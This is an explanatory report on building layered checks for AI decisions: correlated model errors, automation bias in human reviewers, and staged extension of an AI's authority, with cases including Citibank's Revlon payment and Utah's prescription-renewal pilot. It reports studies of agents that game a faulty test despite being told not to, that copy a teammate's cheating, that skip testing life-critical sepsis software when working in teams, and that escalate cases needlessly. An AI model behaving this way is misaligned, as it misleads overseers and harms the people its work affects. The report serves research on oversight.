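Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the improvement may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song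 could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives stronger reasons to choose a checker from a different model family. Models tended to accept wrong answers from their own family, and strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from checks by other families. The gain was smaller when the two models were more alike, so a designer should compare the errors that candidate models actually make before choosing a checker.

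Much of the discouraging evidence about combining models comes from voting, where weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen found that when three models of unequal accuracy voted on hard questions, they scored on average 10 percentage points lower than the best of the three. When the models were about equally accurate, combining answers from three different models scored 2.7 points higher than combining three answers from the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

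An institution that authorizes payments can require both models to approve and send every disagreement to a further check, instead of counting votes. A weak second model then can't overrule a good refusal by the first. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, so even when the majority was wrong, at least one model usually gave a different answer. Requiring both approvals also causes more false rejects. Two independent checks that each wrongly stop 1% of good cases will together stop almost 2%.

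Chen also found that all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs. The joint-failure formula is exact for two checks, but a designer who extends it to ten may badly underestimate how often all ten fail.

### Models as one another's supervisors

Most of these measurements come from models that answered separately. When agents work together, one often manages another or reads its work, which creates new ways for both to go wrong.

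Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius. The shop had lost money, partly because Claudius gave customers discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Neither agent objected to a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead. An employee had to point out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

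Claudius and its manager ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic suspected that the model's training to be helpful made them both too generous. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better than having the manager oversee it, because the rule made Claudius consult new evidence, while the manager mostly applied the same judgment again.

More reviewers can also mean that nobody takes responsibility for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, but no program could meet both, so the models had to choose between them. Some models worked alone, and others worked in teams of one manager and eight programmers.

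With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem if they did notice. Statistically, these differences in behavior accounted for 84% of the average gap.

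Peer review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the software, with a written safety specification for the whole team. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffused responsibility explained less of the difference. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Still, a designer can easily copy the remedy by making one party answerable for the final result and giving that party the power to stop or correct it.

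Agents can also learn bad habits from work that a check has already rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Working alone, 7% of agents did so anyway. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

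Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats also cheated, although the record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

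The experiments covered only programming with a faulty test, but they suggest that other workflows should record rejected cases in a log that auditors can read and working agents can't. Two checks that fail independently in a laboratory can start to fail together once each has access to the other's decisions, so an institution should measure *r* under the conditions in which the checks will run.

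### Four kinds of independence

A designer can often predict which checks will fail together by asking what they share.

- **Evidence:** does the second check use facts that the first did not?
- **Method:** does it reach its verdict in a different way, so that one trick or blind spot won't affect both?
- **Incentive:** would whoever performs the check, or answers its questions, lose something by approving a bad case?
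- **Presentation:** does it see the original case, or the first check's summary and verdict?

Suppose an email asks a company to pay a supplier into a new bank account, and a model has judged the email genuine. The table ranks five possible second checks from weakest to strongest.

| Second check | Evidence | Method | Incentive | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | Same email | Same | Same training | Same, though a fresh session hides the first verdict |
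| Another vendor's model | Same email | Partly different | Partly different training | Same, unless it reads the original email instead of a summary |
| A fixed rule, such as a three-day hold on new accounts | Usually the same | Different | Nothing to gain | Different only if the model doesn't supply the values |
| A lookup in the company's supplier records | Different | Different | Nothing to gain | Different |
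| A call to the number on file | Different | Different | The real supplier loses if the money goes elsewhere | Different, if the caller asks an open question |

The lookup shows that the account has changed, but only the call can establish whether the supplier changed it. The employee should ask which account to pay instead of reading out the new number for confirmation, because a busy person may say yes without checking.

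The ranking of checks depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether the goods arrived, a call to the supplier is a poor check because the supplier gets paid for saying yes. A delivery record from the company's own warehouse is much better. If the question is whether a customer's complaint about a broken lamp is believable, no database contains the answer, and another vendor's model may be the best cheap check. How high a human reviewer ranks depends on what the reviewer sees.

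Using different methods can't make up for relying on the same evidence if that evidence is false. Ten different models may all accept a perfect forgery, just as witnesses and detectives accepted the lookalikes found by face searches.

### Estimating *r* from records

An institution can calculate *r* from known bad cases if both checks judged each one without access to the other's verdict. Many workflows send the second check only the cases that the first approved. In those workflows, the institution also needs to run the second check on a sample of the cases that the first refused, without acting on the results.

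Suppose it has 1,000 confirmed forgeries:

| | Second check caught it | Second check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First check caught it** | 968 | 12 |
| **First check missed it** | 12 | 8 |

Each check missed 20 forgeries, or 2%, and both missed 8, or 0.8%. The correlation is (0.008 − 0.02²) / (0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.39. If the miss rates differ, with *p* for one check and *q* for the other, the formula becomes:

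r = (chance that both miss − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Investigators can find the two groups of 12 from the log of disagreements, but not the 8, because both checks approved those cases. If the institution left out the 8, *r* would be about zero and the checks would seem independent. The institution has to find joint misses some other way, such as through complaints, bank reconciliations, planted errors, or audits of cases that both checks approved. It also has to scale up the audit results, since two forgeries in a random 1% sample represent about 200.

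Eight joint misses are too few for a precise answer. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 per thousand, which puts *r* between about 0.15 and 0.8. Proving that two checks are nearly independent is even harder. If each check misses 2% of forgeries, independent checks would both miss only one in 2,500, so the institution would need many thousands of confirmed forgeries to tell. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

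An estimate from ordinary cases is also a poor guide to how often both checks will fail against an attacker. A fraudster who finds one document that gets past both checks will send it again, so the institution should design some of its planted errors to get past both. It should repeat the estimate whenever either model changes. Until it has enough confirmed errors, it can assume that two models that read the same documents always fail together, and set its payment caps accordingly.

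## Using people as the second check

An institution that cannot find two models with different weaknesses may use a person as the second check. People can do things a model in the workflow usually can't, such as phoning a supplier or asking a colleague who remembers the case. But a reviewer who reads the model's verdict before looking at the case may adopt it, and the two checks will miss the same errors.

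### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. A benefits officer makes an error of commission if she confirms a model's finding of fraud although the file contradicts it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a forged document because the model didn't flag it.

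Researchers first described the bias in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

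| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares good advice with bad advice, so part of each drop may reflect help from the good advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than an institution would tolerate from a deployed model.

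People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, so a reviewer's job doesn't get easier when errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Reviewers can also learn from experience that objecting is usually a mistake. Suppose a model's verdict is wrong in one case in 500, and a careful reviewer catches 95% of the wrong verdicts but also objects to 2% of the right ones. In 10,000 cases she stops 19 errors and about 200 good verdicts, so more than nine in ten of her objections are mistaken. If her colleagues point out each mistaken objection, she will become more reluctant to object and will miss more of the errors. This may be a reasonable response to the feedback she gets, even if it looks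 like carelessness.

### Experiments with reviewers in 2025 and 2026

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They gave their own estimate first and then saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

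The paper reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Many of the 560 involved correct advice, so a designer shouldn't infer that people catch 93% of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change how often the experts gave in to wrong advice, but when they did, their estimates were further off under time pressure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many review screens add such work by letting staff approve a case with one click but making them fill in a form to refuse it.

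Training seems to protect reviewers, though estimates of how much vary. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with written breast-imaging cases, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high in the more highly trained group as in the less trained group, a much larger difference than Dratsch found. Explanations from the model help less reliably. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

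Reviewers also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups followed wrong advice at a rate of 9% or less, and they rejected correct advice more often than that. A reviewer can therefore make a good model's decisions worse, and an institution won't notice if it counts only the errors its reviewers catch.

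### Green's objection to human oversight

Many laws and policies address the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that requiring oversight can do more harm than not requiring it.

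Green starts from evidence that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. If so, requiring them to do it prevents few errors. But the requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to defend or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

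Several of the failures described earlier fit this account. Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on each denial, although the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Michigan's investigators confirmed thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. Green also blames working conditions. In an interview quoted in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), he said overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

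The best argument for using people as the second check is that they can do this work under some conditions, which many experiments didn't provide. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Two more used experts on tasks unlike their own work. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts tasks that matched their jobs. The other studies that did this found much weaker evidence of the bias.

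*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial that also supports the reply. General cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's medical language model, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these, and their assessments with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. But because the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' reports, it excludes any fabrications they overlooked.

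Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and wrong advice still misled them badly, so expertise isn't enough. It also matters whether the reviewer has anything to check the model's output against. A cardiologist can look for a reported feature in the patient's scan. An official who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend has nothing comparable to check, and according to the survey, predictions of this sort can make automation bias worse. Many of the government algorithms that worry Green make such predictions, and his objection is hard to answer in those cases, though the reply is stronger for invoices, documents and scans. In both settings, Green is right that the institution should have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

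### Citibank's three approvals

Even capable reviewers can fail if they all misunderstand the same screen. Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the outstanding principal, according to Midpage's summary of the later appeal.

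The bank's software, Flexcube, could process this transaction only as if the whole loan were being repaid, so staff had to direct the principal to an internal account. As the law firm Cadwalader explains, the software sent any payment out of the bank unless somebody overrode that default. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021) that the override required changes to three fields. Staff changed only one. The bank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to agree, and all three wrongly believed that one field was enough.

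The three approvals gave little more protection than one would have, because each person looked at the same settings and applied the same mistaken rule. That was already one more approval than the EU's AI Act requires for acting on a face search, and a fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too. The approvers needed to see what the settings would do, in a line such as "$894 million will leave the bank". Ordinary code could also have compared that total with the $7.8 million the bank meant to send and stopped the payment, which was more than 100 times too large.

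Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and got back about $385 million from lenders who agreed to return it. Others refused, and a federal judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep the money, partly because the payments matched what Revlon owed them to the cent. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment. A lawyer who worked on a brief in the appeal found five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

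If three reviewers all read a model's summary of a case and none of them opens the file, they can fail in the same way as the people who approved the Revlon payment, although no model was involved in that payment.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with friends at Kenwood High School after football practice. Human reviewers correctly concluded that he had no gun, but armed police came anyway.

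Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
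| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers had therefore cancelled the alert at least 11 minutes before anyone called the police. Officers drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends. The officers had not seen the cancellation, according to Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. Simpson's account draws on the lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026.

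Under the district's procedure, its safety office reviews each alert and calls the police only if it confirms the threat. But the software also sent the unreviewed alert to other people, "for awareness purposes". Fifteen people received this one, 10 of them in the police department, according to The Banner's report on an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. The principal opened the link in a text message and enlarged the image. Enlarging it could have hidden the later message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, then contacted the school's officer without knowing that those staff had already cleared the alert.

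The human check existed, but it controlled only one route from an alert to a police response, and the principal was using another. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* summarizes the inspector general's findings, including that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved.

The inspector general recommended more training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and the use of Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The last two would do more than training, because a principal who believes a student has a gun will probably call for help regardless of training. The district could also send awareness notices only after the review. The review took at most two minutes, and waiting for it would have kept the principal from receiving an unreviewed picture of a possible gun. The police dispatcher could also check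 the alert's status before officers leave and while they are on the way. Neither change would stop a principal who sees a gun in person from calling the police.

A more accurate model would also help. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. With so many false alarms, the reviewers, more than the model, determined which alerts mattered, and anyone who received an alert before the reviewers had finished checking it was almost certainly seeing a false one.

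### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and a model can divide a task well comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,934 women in the trial who received either this standard double reading or a reading supported by AI.

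In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or below, and two read each one that scored 10 (about 7% of the total). For higher-risk examinations, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first. Radiologists were instructed to read the images and turn the marks on only at the end. They could see the risk score throughout, and they made every decision about whether to call a woman back for further tests.

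Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They followed the women for two years to find *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next scheduled round or within those two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
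| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Compared with double reading, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings instead of 2.4.

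A radiologist who sees a low score might relax and miss a cancer, and no second radiologist would read that examination. If this had happened often, the AI group would have had more interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in that group and 93 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which just meets the trial's requirement to rule out a 20% increase. So the trial shows that cutting the readings did not make screening much worse on this measure, and the higher sensitivity suggests that it made screening better.

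The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. But several of the features address problems that reviewers had elsewhere.

The model's score determined how much attention an examination received, but a radiologist still read every one, and the model could not clear a woman or call her back. The scores also helped with the problem of rare targets. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know when cancer was more likely, so that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This deliberately uses the influence that causes automation bias, and it works only if the scores are good.

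The radiologists could also overrule the model, and they often did. They were instructed to call back women in the model's highest-risk group, about 1% of examinations, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists had years of practice, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Follow-up tests on the women they called back also showed them whether their suspicions had been right, whereas a clerk who approves invoices may never find out whether an approval was correct.

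Hernström and colleagues note that the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that calls back relatively few women. Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, since some would never have caused harm. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use the method.

### How many reviewers it takes

An institution that promises human review has to pay for the time it takes. Suppose a model handles 6,000 cases a day and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing every case would take 400 hours a day. If a reviewer has 6.7 productive hours a day after breaks, meetings and training, the institution needs about 60 reviewers on duty. If each is available for 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, it needs to employ about 71. At Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per case, one person could finish all 6,000 in two hours.

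An institution with 15 reviewers and 6,000 model verdicts a day can review every case for one minute, or review the 1,500 riskiest cases for four minutes each and accept the model's verdicts on the rest. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 verdicts are wrong, and 70% of those errors are in the 1,500 riskiest cases. Suppose also that reviewers catch 20% of errors in a one-minute review and 70% in a four-minute review. They would then catch 12 errors by reviewing every case and about 29 by reviewing only the riskiest.

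| Arrangement | Reviewers on duty | Time per case | Errors caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 6,000 properly | 60 | 4 minutes | 42 |
| Review all 6,000 quickly | 15 | 1 minute | 12 |
| Review the riskiest 1,500 properly | 15 | 4 minutes | 29 |

The same staff catch more than twice as many errors when the institution leaves most cases to the model. This requires the institution to be able to pick out the risky cases, and it should still sample the others, as in the invoice example. It should also say openly that a model decides the remaining 4,500. If staff instead reviewed every case for one minute, the institution could claim that a person checks each one, which is the false reassurance Green describes.

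Where the law entitles people to a human decision, the institution has to hire enough reviewers or send fewer cases through the model.

### Designing the reviewer's job

Reviewers should judge the evidence before they see the model's conclusion. The screen can show the invoice, the order and the delivery record first, and the model's conclusion only after the reviewer has entered a decision. This doesn't remove the model's influence, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. But it leaves a record of every change of mind. If the 67 assessments in which the experts switched sides had gone to a second expert, that expert would have seen all 38 mistakes by reviewing only 12% of the cases.

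Hiding the model's verdict is harder when reviewers receive only flagged cases, because they know the model flagged each one. The institution can mix in some unflagged cases without labelling them. It could also follow the Swedish trial and show a general level of risk while hiding the specific finding, provided it measures the errors that get through, as the trial did with interval cancers.

A reviewer's refusal has to block every way the act could still go ahead. At Kenwood, the cancellation would also have had to reach the principal and the police dispatcher. The approval screen should state the consequence in plain terms, such as the amount that will leave the bank or the date on which a family's payments will stop. Refusing should take no more clicks than approving. If nobody reviews a case in time, the system shouldn't treat the silence as approval. Most payments can wait, but when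 the case is a possible gun, the institution needs to decide beforehand who will act and on what evidence.

Reviewers also need enough time for difficult cases. Someone with a target of 15 cases an hour who spends 20 minutes phoning a supplier falls four cases behind, and will hesitate to phone the next one. The institution can leave such cases out of the target, or let the reviewer pass them to colleagues who have no hourly quota. It can also judge reviewers by how many planted errors they catch and how often they stop good cases in a fair sample, instead of by speed or agreement with the model.

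Managers should not punish a reviewer for delaying a case that turns out to be fine. When the model is wrong only once in 500 cases, even the careful reviewer described earlier stops about ten good cases for every bad one. If each of those ten counts against her, she can protect her record by approving everything.

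## Testing, extending and withdrawing a model's authority

Each case a reviewer checks is also evidence of how often the model is right. With enough of these results, the institution may be able to stop reviewing some kinds of case and spend the time on others. It should do this in stages, and decide beforehand which results would allow each stage and which would reverse it.

### Four stages

A model starts with no authority. It records a verdict on each case, while staff decide as usual without seeing the verdict. Later stages give its verdicts more effect on decisions.

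| Stage | Effect of the verdict | What allows the next stage | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the existing process | None | Enough cases of each kind, with errors below a limit set beforehand | It has no authority to lose. The designers fix it and start again |
| Review before the act | A proposal that a person must approve | Reviewers seldom stop a verdict, and they catch planted errors | One serious error, or the same error repeatedly |
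| Review after the act | The act goes ahead, and a person reads every case within days | Few reversals, all made in time to prevent lasting harm | An error that nobody could undo, or errors above the limit |
| Sampling | The act goes ahead, and a person reads a share of cases | This is the last stage | Errors above the limit, a jump in complaints or successful appeals, or a changed model |

An institution should base the limits on the harm that errors would cause. If it sets them only after seeing the test results, it will be tempted to choose limits that the model has already met.

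When the model and the staff disagree in the first stage, either may be wrong, so someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the model should settle the disagreement. That reviewer should also read some cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same thing.

Reviewing an action afterward is useful only if the institution can still undo it. An agency can restart a benefit within days, but a company can rarely recover a large transfer to a fraudster, so large transfers should stay at the stage where review comes before action. Different kinds of cases can be at different stages, even if one model handles them all.

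### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has used a version of this procedure since January 2026 for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs the system under an agreement that suspends some state licensing rules. A patient proves their identity, photographs a pill bottle or label, and answers a chatbot's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system also checks a national prescription database. If the case fits its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a physician.

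The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

Published accounts of the phases differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. The agreement itself is stricter. It is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". It sets out three phases:

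1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later made phase two harder to reach. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

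The agreement skips the stage in which the model runs but its decisions have no effect. Doctronic instead offered a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician 81% of the time and a matching treatment plan 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-authored the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days. Doctronic could have tested its system, at no risk to patients, on several thousand renewal requests that physicians had already decided, although this wouldn't have tested how well the chatbot questions people.

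The agreement also lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. It doesn't specify a result that would return the AI to an earlier phase, although the state can end the pilot at any time. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, does set pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires that system to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

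### The results from the first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
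| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician accepted it | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

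The 97% figure is biased upward. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first accepted and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in 86% of cases.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, as Fierce Healthcare notes, and judged each one on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not have known about it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the pharmacy database lacks laboratory results, discharge summaries and new diagnoses, and that these matter most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers.

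The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to patients' health records. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and they are among the people the pilot could help most. The office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. But in the same memo it proposed requiring current laboratory results for three drugs still on the list that prevent blood clots: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel.

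The disagreements don't appear to have been dangerous. In most of them, the physician wanted something like a confirmatory lab result. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic itself rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, officials told the medical board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This comparison is sensible for judgments on which competent doctors differ, but it can't reveal facts that none of them had.

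The results support continuing phase one but only weakly support phase two, because 91% and 97% would both fall short of the 98% that the state requires of Legion.

### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, before the results came out, and called for the program to be "immediately suspended". Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because doses need adjusting and side effects and interactions can appear at any time.

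Doctronic sees most renewals as routine. In a post quoted by Medical Economics (2026), it argued that renewal "doesn't require much clinical judgement" for someone whose blood pressure medicine hasn't changed in two years. The May figures partly support both Doctronic and the board. Physicians thought that about a quarter of requests needed more than a routine renewal, counting the escalations they endorsed and the renewals the first physician questioned, and the rest looked routine to them. But someone has to work out which requests are routine, and the board's objection applies to letting the AI do that alone.

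The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the normal standard of care. They kept the power to change or cancel the program and invited the board to examine the data. This answered the call for immediate suspension well, but it did not specify what evidence would justify phase two. In June the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "independently validated evidence" of safety.

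The criticism had some effect. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, and the state has since begun one. The state also formed a working group with the board and removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches) from the list. Removing individual drugs is a useful way to withdraw authority because patients who take other drugs can keep using the service.

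The office also proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Having to pay for its system's mistakes would give the company more reason to look for them.

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and the state treats any continuation as a new decision. So on the public record, the AI has recommended many prescription renewals but has not authorized any by itself.

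Delay can also harm patients, who may stop taking medicine they need if they can't get a refill. But patients can still request renewals at any hour while physicians review every case. The review mainly makes renewals somewhat slower, and the company has to pay for the physicians' time.

### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians find no errors at all in 250 cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)^250. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so any higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. In general, after *n* cases without an error:

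highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives a 95% upper bound, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a 1.2% error rate, a system that renewed 2,000 prescriptions a day would make 24 mistakes daily. One error among the 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

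The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, and 250 cases split evenly among nine would give about 28 in each. A class with no errors in 28 cases could still have an error rate of 10%. The state's change to 250 prescriptions per group is therefore an improvement, even if it slows the pilot. Early users may also differ from later ones, for instance by being healthier or better at describing their symptoms.

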